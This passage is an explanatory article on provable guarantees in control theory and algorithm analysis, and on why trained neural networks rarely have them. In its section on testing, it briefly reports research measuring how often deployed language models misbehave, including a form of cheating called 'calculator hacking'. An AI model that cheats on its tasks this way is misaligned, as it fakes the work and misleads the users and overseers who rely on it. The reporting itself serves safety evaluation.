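# Provable guarantees in control theory and algorithm analysis, and why they are hard to obtain for neural networks

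## What does it mean to guarantee how a system behaves?

In control engineering and computer science, a guarantee is a theorem that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, given stated assumptions. Control engineers prove such theorems about autopilots and factory machinery, for example that a gust of wind or a jolt will not set off a growing oscillation. Computer scientists prove them about algorithms, for example that a sorting routine never needs more than a certain number of steps for any list of a given length. Neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, mostly lack such guarantees, in large part because people build them differently. Their makers rely on testing instead.

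### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when its sensor reads 19 degrees Celsius or less, turns it off at 21 or more, and leaves it as it was in between. A guarantee about this thermostat has four parts. The system is the thermostat, the heater and the room. Engineers call a controller and the thing it controls, taken together, a closed loop. The allowed inputs are all the ways the weather can vary while the outdoor temperature stays between −10 and 15 degrees. The property is that once the room is between 18.5 and 21.5 degrees, it stays in that range. The assumptions are that the sensor is accurate to within half a degree, that the heater responds at once and can warm the room even when it is −10 outside, and that nothing else warms the room.

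The proof is short. While the heater is on, the room warms. By the time the true temperature reaches 21.5, the sensor reads at least 21, so the heater has gone off. The room then cools, because it is colder outside. By the time it drops to 18.5, the sensor reads at most 19, so the heater has come back on. This argument covers every possible winter in which the assumptions hold. If somebody leaves a window open on a freezing night, the heater can't keep up and the room may well drop to 15 degrees. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies, because it assumes that the room warms whenever the heater is on.

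Computer scientists write such a guarantee as E, M ⊨ P, which means that the system M satisfies the property P in environment E (Wing, 2020, *Trustworthy AI*). A program that tries to verify this takes E, M and P as inputs and answers yes or no (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). If the answer is no, it usually also gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates P. For example, if we drop the assumption about the sensor, the sensor can stick at 20 while the heater is on, and the room overheats. E includes both the allowed inputs and the assumptions, but it helps to keep them separate, because the designer expects the inputs to vary, whereas someone has to check that the assumptions hold.

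How hard that checking is depends on where the system runs. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware) with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Such a proof relies on a fixed, known model of the machine, whereas a robot acts in surroundings its designer only partly knows.

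### Every input, most inputs, and the average

Some mathematical claims about a system hold for every input, while others hold only with high probability or on average. Interviewed in *Machine learning in the wild* (Beyer, 2015), Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley researcher in machine learning and control, gave the example of adding up twenty numbers, each either 1 or −1. The sum is at most 20, which is a claim about every input. If fair coin flips decide the signs, the sum lies between −8 and 8 about 96 per cent of the time, which is a claim that holds with high probability. The sum is zero on average, but it still reaches 20 about once in a million tries.

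If someone picks the signs on purpose, only the first claim still holds. The other two need an assumption about where the inputs come from, in this case independent flips of a fair coin. Most of the theorems that statisticians prove about machine learning are generalisation bounds, which hold with high probability and need an assumption of this kind.

A system can do well on average and still fail badly. A room that is 30 degrees by day and 10 by night averages a comfortable 20. An image classifier may correctly identify almost all road signs in ordinary photographs but fail to recognise a stop sign with graffiti on it, an example Wing cites. Such signs are rare enough that they barely change the average, but anyone with spray paint can make one.

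Insisting on the strongest guarantee can limit performance. Recht pointed out that the most robust system is the one that does nothing, and that improving performance usually means giving up some safety. Control engineers treat turbulence as an arbitrary disturbance up to some size and design for the worst case within that limit, which is easier than predicting the air but may make the design cautious. Recht did not want to rely on worst-case analysis alone, because real conditions are rarely that bad. That seems right for image search, where a strange result does little harm, but less so for a car.

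### How far testing goes

A weaker guarantee would claim only that a system behaves correctly with high probability. Whether running the system many times can establish such a claim depends on how rare the failures must be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying airliners, sets the acceptable probability of failures that would normally destroy the aircraft on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

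Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to fellow surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a disaster rate above 3 per cent.

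If we count each flight hour as a trial, showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined the possible ways around this problem. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. The first failure of such a system would take 1.14 million years on average to appear with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli argue that a faulty program has a failure rate even though software does not wear out and a program is simply right or wrong. Inputs arrive at random, so the program fails at random, whenever an input triggers the fault.

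Some engineers hoped to predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from how it improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would meet their target after 23 repairs, but that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.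 Butler and Finelli do find one case where testing is practical, a system that receives one input a day and can be tested on a rig that processes each input in a tenth of a second. Testing it would take a little over a year. The same rig would not speed up testing for a flight control system, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

Cars need less reliability than airliners, but demonstrating it still takes a great deal of driving. The research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly that of American drivers, would take 275 million miles without a failure, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving around the clock (quoted in Smith (2018), *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, on a mailing list of safety engineers). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with 93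 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, by its own count, than human drivers would have had. That is good evidence that the cars are safer than people in the places where they drive. But the 3/n rule assumes that the system stays the same, so strictly speaking every change to the software restarts the count. At RAND's assumed 25 miles an hour, 275 million miles takes about 11 million hours, and even that long without a failure would fall short of the airliner figure by a factor of nearly 300.

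Chatbots have so many conversations that failures too rare to show up in testing can still occur after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new one write the next reply. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. However, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of cheating they call calculator hacking, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. All of these failures are very frequent by the standards of aviation. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of one million, but would occur about a hundred times in a billion.

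In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query brings out a bad behaviour. They find that the highest such probability grows in a regular way with the number of queries, and they use this trend to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The forecasts are useful for catching problems early, but they are extrapolations, like extending a line through a program's bug counts, and no theorem guarantees that the trend will continue.

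A test record is stronger evidence when combined with other grounds for confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a statistical study of self-driving cars, combines them in this way, but concedes that for extremely high reliability the other evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs before testing starts. Without such beliefs, successful tests can even lower confidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) drop the assumption that test runs are independent, and show that an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually lose some of it as successful tests accumulate. This happens because a long clean record also fits a program whose test runs all resembled one another, and such runs are poor evidence about anything else.

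The best source of strong confidence in a system before testing is an understanding of why it works. A proof is the most exact form of that understanding, and as Wing notes, it removes the need to try inputs one by one. Doubt remains about the proof's assumptions, but this is often much easier to resolve. For example, checking that a temperature sensor is accurate to half a degree takes an afternoon.

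### What training produces

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. A small controller may have a few hundred weights, and a large language model has billions.

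The makers of a neural network set its weights by gradient descent rather than by hand. They first choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over a set of training examples. A computer then calculates, for each weight, how much a small increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, estimates ∂L/∂w from a few randomly chosen examples at a time. Recht described it as the foundation of how people train neural networks.

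Since the loss is an average, training directly targets the weakest of the three kinds of claim. Suppose a small network is trained to run the heater on the records of one mild winter, with the average distance from 20 degrees as the loss. It might well keep the room closer to 20 than the old thermostat did. But on a night at −10, the network receives numbers unlike any in the records, and its low loss is no evidence about what it will do with them. Researchers call this difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use distribution shift. Its source can be unexpected. In the OpenAI forecasts, the largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and the real working environment, such as the tools available to the model, and much less from changes in what users asked.

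It is also harder to state a guarantee for a trained network. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes people from other objects in front of a car, and doubt that anyone could even list all the features of rush-hour traffic that matter. They advise specifying the behaviour of the whole car, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from everything around it. Wing adds the data to the formula as a further assumption, D, because a network is only meant to work on certain kinds of data and the guarantee need not cover all possible data. Someone must then describe in advance the data the network will encounter, and Wing asks how anyone could trust that description.

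The designer of the thermostat relied on the fact that a cold room warms up when the heater is on and a warm one cools when it is off, and the proof mostly restates this fact. For harder systems, control engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path the system can take. Algorithm designers likewise build an algorithm around some fact that makes it work. Gradient descent finds weights that make a neural network score well on the training examples, but it doesn't provide a comparable reason why the network works. Wing compares the result to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would probably never write.

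A theorem about a trained neural network is still possible. The network's weights are known and define a fixed function, which either has a given property over a given set of inputs or does not. But someone has to find the proof after training, for a function that nobody designed with a proof in mind.

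## How do control engineers prove that a system stays stable and safe?

A control engineer usually designs a controller with a proof in mind, starting from a mathematical model of the system. The model has a state, a list of numbers that contains everything about the present that affects the future. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed, because the angle alone doesn't determine where it swings next. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write the change from one moment to the next as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), where x is the state, u is the controller's command, and w is the disturbance, which is everything else that acts on the system, such as wind.

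With feedback, the command u is a function of the measured state x. Once the engineer has fixed that function, only w remains free, and a guarantee is a claim about every w up to a stated size. Feedback corrects errors that nobody predicted, but a correction that is too strong or too late adds to the error, and the system swings further each time. Stability proofs are mainly meant to rule this out.

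### Lyapunov functions

An equilibrium is a state in which the system would remain if nothing disturbed it. It is stable if the system stays close whenever it starts close enough, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it over time. For most nonlinear systems, nobody can prove stability by solving the equations for every starting point. In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove it without solving them.

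The engineer looks for a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium and grows with distance from it. If V never rises from one step to the next, the equilibrium is stable. If V falls at every step by at least some amount that depends only on that distance, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. For a pendulum with friction, V is essentially the energy. The pendulum keeps losing energy, so it must eventually hang still.

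For the system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), let V = x². After one step V is 0.81x², a fall of 19 per cent. This calculation holds for every starting point and every future step.

With more than one state variable, the squared distance from the origin may not work as V. Suppose x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 2x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t). From x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the squared distance x₁² + x₂² rises from 1 to 4.25 in the first step, even though the system eventually settles. V = x₁² + 10x₂² works. From the same starting point, its first four values are 10, 6.5, 4.6 and 2.4, and some algebra shows that it also falls from every other nonzero starting point. For linear systems, a standard calculation finds a suitable V whenever the system is asymptotically stable. No such calculation exists for nonlinear systems in general, so engineers rely on physical insight, computer search and, more recently, neural networks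 trained to propose a V.

With a disturbance w(t), the system becomes x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), where |w| is at most 0.1. V no longer falls at every step, because a nonzero disturbance at x = 0 moves the system away from zero. But |x(t+1)| is at most 0.9|x(t)| + 0.1, so once |x| is at most 1, it stays at most 1. If |x| starts above 1, the excess shrinks by at least 10 per cent a step, so |x| either falls to 1 or below, or gets arbitrarily close to 1. This bound cannot be made smaller, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 makes x converge to 1.

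Applying the inequality over and over gives

|x(t)| ≤ 0.9ᵗ · |x(0)| + 10 · max|w|.

The term with x(0) is the effect of the starting point, which fades with time, and the other term is the effect of the disturbance, which is proportional to the largest |w|. Control theorists call a system input-to-state stable if it has a bound of this form. In general the two terms can be more complicated functions, as long as the one for the starting point fades with time and the one for the disturbance shrinks to zero with the size of the disturbance. Under the matching Lyapunov condition, V can rise by an amount that depends on |w|. With V = |x| in this example, the change in V is at most −0.1|x| + |w|, which is negative whenever |x| is more than ten times |w|.

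Schoellig and colleagues count errors in the model as part of w, along with outside disturbances. For example, if the model uses a factor of 0.9 but the true factor is 0.92, one can include the missing 0.02x in w. The proof then covers the real system too, provided that engineers know a limit on how large w can get.

### Staying inside limits

Stability alone doesn't keep a system inside its limits. A lift that always settles at the right floor may still overshoot it by a metre on the way. A system that is inside its limits now may also be unable to stay there. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, 40 metres from a wall, can't stop in time if its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, because it needs 55 metres to stop.

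Engineers therefore look for an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. The thermostat's range of 18.5 to 21.5 degrees was an example. If an invariant set lies within the safety limits, a system that starts in the set will always stay within them.

Engineers can prove that a set is invariant with a barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In the simplest version, h may fall by at most a fixed fraction of its value in one step, say 20 per cent. A positive number that falls by at most 20 per cent at a time never becomes negative, so the system cannot leave the set. For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. At 80 metres h is 25. At 40 metres it is −15, so the driver is already too late to stop. Full braking keeps h constant, so the car will never hit the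 wall if its controller brakes fully by the time h reaches zero.

In the example where each step multiplies x by 0.9 and adds a push of up to 0.1, suppose |x| must stay below 2, and let h = 2 − |x|. After one step, h is at least 0.9h + 0.1, so it never shrinks by more than 10 per cent. If h starts positive, it therefore stays positive, and |x| stays below 2 forever. A limit of 0.5 would fail, because a step with a push of 0.1 takes x from 0.5 to 0.55.

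Another tool is the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from given starting points under the allowed disturbances. If x starts anywhere between −2 and 2, it is within 1.9 of zero after one step and within 1.81 after two. The system is safe if no reachable set overlaps the forbidden region. Engineers can also work backwards from the forbidden region to find every state from which some disturbance could force the system into it, whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set.

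The backward calculation takes a lot of computation because the usual methods work on a grid that covers the whole state space. With 100 values for each variable, a grid for the car's distance and speed has 10,000 points. A grid for a drone with twelve state variables, for its position, orientation and their rates of change, would have 10²⁴. Barrier functions need no grid, but they are hard to find for nonlinear systems and usually certify only part of the largest safe set. Engineers can also use a barrier function while the system runs, in a safety filter that corrects any command that would take the system out of the certified set.

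### How wrong the model may be

Every proof so far depends on numbers in a model, and nobody knows those numbers exactly. A robustness margin measures how far the real system can differ from the model before the guarantee fails.

In the system x(t+1) = x(t) + b · u(t), b is the strength with which the command u acts on the state x. The engineer believes that b is 1 and chooses u(t) = −0.5x(t), so that x halves at every step. For any other b, x(t+1) = (1 − 0.5b) · x(t). The size of x shrinks as long as 1 − 0.5b lies between −1 and 1, which is true for every b between 0 and 4. The command's effect could therefore be almost four times as strong as the engineer thinks, and the loop would still be stable.

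If the measurement arrives one step late, a delay the model leaves out, the command becomes −0.5x(t−1) and the loop becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5b · x(t−1). Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + 0.5b = 0, and the loop is stable if both roots have magnitude less than 1. Their product is 0.5b, so this condition fails once b reaches 2. It holds for every b between 0 and 2, which is half the stable range without the delay.

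With b = 3, the loop without a delay goes 1, −0.5, 0.25, and continues towards zero. With the delay, and starting from a steady value of 1, it goes −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.6, and the swings keep growing. The original calculation was correct, but it assumed no delay.

Engineers traditionally state two stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the feedback loop can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the additional lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. Engineers have to calculate these margins separately, because a controller that is optimal for its model can still have almost no margin.

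The best-known example concerns a method called LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian). Its simpler relative, the linear-quadratic regulator, assumes that sensors measure the whole state, and minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. That regulator always has good margins, so the loop stays stable if its gain is wrong by any factor above one half, or if it lags by up to 60 degrees. LQG handles the more common case where sensors measure only part of the state. It adds a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the rest from noisy measurements. The combination is optimal on average if the model is right and the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve).

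Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, proved that the combination has no guaranteed margins, using a counterexample with two state variables, one command and one measurement. Let m be the true gain divided by the gain in the model. Stability requires that (m − 1) · d · f be less than 1, where d grows with the assumed strength of the noise and f grows with the weight placed on errors relative to control effort. Both d and f are always above 4, so even in the best case a gain 6.25 per cent too high makes the loop unstable. If both are 102, a gain 0.01 per cent too high is enough. Engineers had often raised the assumed noise and the weight on errors in the hope of making a design less sensitive.

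LQG is still provably optimal, but only for average cost under an exact model. Doyle advised designers to test the margins of each design, and suggested that adding fictitious noise to the filter's model might improve them. If the designer of the same plant assumes noise that enters together with the command, and makes it a million times stronger, the loop tolerates a sixfold gain instead of an 8 per cent increase. However, the filter is then no longer optimal for the real noise.

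### Small gains and H-infinity

After Doyle's counterexample, researchers developed robust control, in which proofs are based on an assumed limit on the size of the model error. Its central tool is the small-gain theorem. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify any signal. By the theorem, if two stable systems feed into each other and their gains multiply to less than 1, the loop they form is stable.

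This is because a signal comes back smaller each time it travels around the loop. If the product of the gains is g < 1, the total effect of a disturbance of size 1 is at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g). Similarly, a microphone near its own loudspeaker howls when sound comes back louder than it went in, and turning the volume down far enough stops the howl, whatever the shape of the room.

To use the theorem, engineers treat the model as one system and its error as the other. The b in the earlier example can be written as 1 + δ, where δ is the error. The model system is then x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + v(t), which has a gain of 2 because a constant v brings x to 2v. The error system is v(t) = −0.5δ · x(t), which has a gain of 0.5|δ|. The product of the two gains is |δ|, so the theorem guarantees stability when |δ| is below 1, which means b is between 0 and 2.

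But the loop without a delay is stable up to b = 4. The theorem misses half of this range because it uses only the size of the error, not its sign. An error of −1 makes b zero, so the commands have no effect and the loop fails. The theorem must therefore exclude an error of +1 as well. In return, it covers not only a wrong constant but also errors that change over time or depend on the past in complicated ways. The loop is stable as long as the error's gain stays small enough.

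For linear systems, engineers can recover some of the loss by applying the theorem at each frequency separately. In the one-step delay example with b = 1, the delay, treated as an error, has a gain of up to 1, and the product of 1 and 2 is too large for the theorem to guarantee stability. But the delay has the most effect on fast signals and very little on slow ones, which the model amplifies most. The product of the gains is at most two-thirds at every frequency, so the loop is stable.

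H-infinity design uses the small-gain theorem to choose a controller. It seeks the controller that minimises the H-infinity norm, which is the largest gain of a stable linear system over all frequencies. If the gain as seen from the model error is at most γ, the loop stays stable for any stable error with a gain below 1/γ. Designers add weights that grow with frequency, because models of physical systems are usually least accurate for fast motions. H-infinity design minimises a worst case, whereas LQG minimises an average cost under one model.

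### Controllers that adjust themselves

Some engineers preferred to let the controller learn the system's unknown constants while it ran. Such an adaptive controller changes its own settings in response to the errors it measures. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable from any starting point, even though the designer didn't know the constants.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examined what these proofs assumed. The designer had to know the relative degree, which is roughly how many stages of accumulation lie between a command and its effect, and an upper limit on the number of state variables. Nobody knows either for a real machine, because the model always leaves out some fast vibration or lag.

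Rohrs and colleagues found that the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain. It multiplies the tracking error by another signal from the loop and adds up the product over time. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, their product usually has a constant part, just as sin² averages one half, and the running total of that constant grows without limit. Hum from electrical wiring can supply such a wave. The small-gain theorem cannot prove stability when the loop contains an infinite gain.

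In the simulations, the designer's model had one state variable, and the real system had two more, which were well damped and about fifteen times as fast. A constant command and a modest sine wave in the measured output were enough to make the loop unstable. At one frequency, the system lagged by half a cycle, so the corrections arrived reversed and amplified the oscillation. At half that frequency, the output seemed to settle while one of the controller's settings drifted slowly, until the loop suddenly broke down. Halving the sine wave's amplitude only delayed the breakdown, which took about four times as long, so a short test would have missed it.

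The paper set off a long argument. In a commentary printed with it, Karl Johan Åström, one of the founders of the field, agreed that a steady command lets the settings drift, and explained that a more varied command can hold them in place. Where the command can't be relied on to vary enough, he recommended that the controller monitor its signals and, when they carry too little information, add small test signals or stop adapting. Rohrs and colleagues had already cautioned that varied signals do not always work, since they must be strong enough at low frequencies to outweigh the disturbances. They advised using adaptive controllers only where the system can switch to a backup known to be stable.

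*Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, a later paper by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, goes further by proving that the loop withstands unmodelled dynamics when its adjustable settings are kept within fixed limits. The theorem applies to linear systems in which sensors measure the whole state. The linear-quadratic regulator has its good margins under the same condition, which many real systems do not meet.

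### The X-15

An adaptive controller flew long before anyone had such proofs. The X-15 rocket plane climbed as high as 354,000 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work. The right controller gain changed enormously as the plane climbed and descended. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive system designed to raise the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble, close to instability, and then hold it there.

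NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), a report by the centre that flew the aircraft, states that the system worked well on most of its 65 flights. It did not need accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics, and pilots preferred it to the fixed controllers of the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. Its weakness was the actuators, which could turn the control surfaces by at most 26 degrees a second. When the electronics commanded a faster rate, the surfaces lagged behind.

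Actuator limits can restrict where a stability proof holds. The system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) is unstable by itself, but setting u(t) = −0.7x(t) halves x at every step. Suppose the actuator can only deliver inputs between −1 and 1. At x = 6, the formula gives u = −4.2, but the actuator delivers −1, and x rises to 6.2. Once x exceeds 5, no controller can bring the system back. The proof for the linear model therefore holds only in a region around zero, and a large enough disturbance pushes the system out of it.

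On the X-15, large commands also masked the small oscillation that the control system used to gauge its gain. As a result, the gain rose above the stable limit, and the oscillation grew until the actuators were moving as fast as they could, after which it sustained itself. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so when pitch used all the available motion, none was left for roll. On two flights, this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

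In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr use recorded data to reconstruct Major Michael Adams's flight of 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported a computer malfunction and then the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept reporting that the flight looked good. The aircraft yawed off its heading and went into a spin. After three turns it came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive control system began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

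The controller did not start the accident, but it probably caused the aircraft to break up during the dive. The two accounts differ slightly on how. NASA's 1971 report describes a loss of damping and control that let the motions left over from the spin continue until the forces exceeded the structure's strength. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation of the control surfaces itself produced the destructive loads. Adams had left the adaptive system engaged after switching to manual control, and they think disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also blame the untested experiment, the displays, and ground control, which they think could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it.

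The stability proofs for adaptive control came a decade after the crash, so the crash did not refute them. But those proofs were also about models without rate limits on the actuators. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the first and only flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. NASA did not abandon adaptive control. According to its article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

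### What robustness costs

A robust controller has to work for a set of systems, which makes it slower than a controller designed for one known system. Take x(t+1) = x(t) + b · u(t) again, with u = −kx. If the engineer knows that b is 1, then k = 1 brings x to zero in one step. If b could be anything from 0.25 to 4, the fixed k with the best worst case is 0.47. In that worst case, x shrinks by only 12 per cent a step and takes 37 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the engineer doesn't know whether b is positive or negative, no fixed k stabilizes the system in both cases.

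Limits on the state have a similar drawback. In the example with 0.9, the guaranteed range is ten times the largest push. An engineer who doubles the assumed push as a precaution also doubles the range, which may then exceed the limits. Schoellig and colleagues note that when the uncertainty is large, strict limits can be impossible to meet or can make the controller excessively cautious. Many designers therefore use soft limits, which the system may exceed at a penalty. Others, particularly in machine learning, limit only the expected total of violations, so the guarantee holds on average rather than for every disturbance.

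Engineers have to estimate how large the set of possible systems should be, because no theorem determines it. They measure how the real machine responds at different frequencies, then add an allowance for what the measurements may have missed. If the allowance is too small, the real machine may lie outside the set, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. If it is too large, the controller will be sluggish, or there may be no controller that works for the whole set.

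## How do computer scientists prove limits on an algorithm's worst performance?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as putting a list in order. Computer scientists prove how badly an algorithm can do on any input, much as control engineers prove what a loop does under any disturbance. Computer scientists have an easier task in one respect. Control engineers have to model a machine that they can only measure, but an algorithm is already a mathematical object, so the theorem is about the algorithm itself. Someone still has to check that the programmer wrote it down correctly and that the hardware works.

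### Counting steps

The worst-case running time of an algorithm is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of a given size. For sorting, computer scientists usually count each comparison of two items as a step.

Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and places each among those already in order, comparing it with them in turn. The fifth item may need four comparisons, the fourth three, and so on, so sorting five items takes at most 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. It needs at most eight comparisons for five items.

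No method based on comparisons can guarantee to sort five items in fewer than seven comparisons. Five items can arrive in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, and the method has to tell them all apart. An opponent who hasn't fixed the order in advance can answer each comparison in whichever way leaves more orders possible. The first answer then leaves at least 60 orders, and the next five leave at least 30, 15, 8, 4 and 2. After six comparisons, at least two orders still fit all the answers, so a method that stops there will get one of them wrong. A more intricate method than merge sort never needs more than seven.

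This argument covers every comparison method, including those nobody has invented yet. In general, k comparisons have at most 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, so sorting n items takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is 18,488,885. Merge sort needs at most 18,951,425, so no other comparison method can improve on its worst case by more than about 2.5 per cent. The argument assumes that comparisons are the only source of information. If the items are all whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can sort them by counting how many there are of each, without comparing any.

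### Deciding without knowing the future

Some algorithms have to act before they have received all their input. The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. A skier who knew the length in advance would rent throughout if the season was shorter than ten days, and otherwise buy on the first day, so the lowest possible cost for a season of T days is the smaller of T and 10.

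Suppose the skier rents for nine days and buys on the tenth. If the season ends within nine days, this costs no more than the best choice. If it lasts longer, the skier pays 9 + 10 = 19 instead of 10. An algorithm's competitive ratio is the largest possible ratio of its cost, without knowledge of the future, to the lowest cost achievable with that knowledge. Here it is 1.9.

No other deterministic rule has a lower ratio. Any such rule either never buys or buys on a fixed day k, if the season lasts that long. In the worst case for a rule that buys, the season ends on the day of the purchase, and the skier has paid k − 1 in rent and 10 for the skis, or k + 9 in total. If k is at most 10, the best choice would have cost k, and the ratio is 1 + 9/k, which is at least 1.9. If k is more than 10, the best choice would have cost 10, and the ratio is (k + 9)/10, which is at least 2. A skier who never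 buys can end up paying any multiple of the best cost.

A skier who picks the day at random, with suitable probabilities, can lower the ratio to about 1.54 for the expected cost, assuming that the length of the season doesn't depend on the skier's random choice. A forecast of the season, even from a neural network, can also help when it is accurate, but the bound of 1.9 holds whatever the weather.

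### Problems that may have no fast algorithm

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size n, such as n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

For many problems, people know a fast way to check a solution but no fast way to find one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking it takes seconds. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has published a proof.

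A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers usually translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into it. A common starting point is 3SAT, in which the input is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

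Vertex cover is a problem about graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). The task is to find the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge, like placing as few guards as possible at the junctions of a museum so that every corridor has a guard at one end or both. To translate 3SAT into vertex cover, computer scientists draw a triangle for each clause, with one corner for each of its three terms, and join every corner labelled x to every corner labelled "not x", and likewise for the other variables. Any cover must include at least two corners of each triangle. If it includes exactly two, it leaves out one corner of each triangle, and no edge joins these corners. Their terms don't contradict each other, so they can all be true together, which makes every clause true. The same steps work in reverse. With m clauses, the formula therefore has a solution exactly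 when the graph has a cover of 2m vertices, and a fast algorithm for vertex cover would also solve 3SAT.

Such a proof shows that a problem is hard only on the condition that P and NP differ. Conditions like this can turn out to be false. Many sharper lower bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, which OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97 to 95 per cent. He raised it to 96 in November 2026, when both companies proved an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ.

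NP-hardness is also about the worst case. Fortnow (2025) points out in *AI and Intro Theory* that current software solves or closely approximates many practical instances of NP-hard problems, so a hardness proof that was once a reason to give up is now a reason to try other approaches.

### Getting close to the best answer

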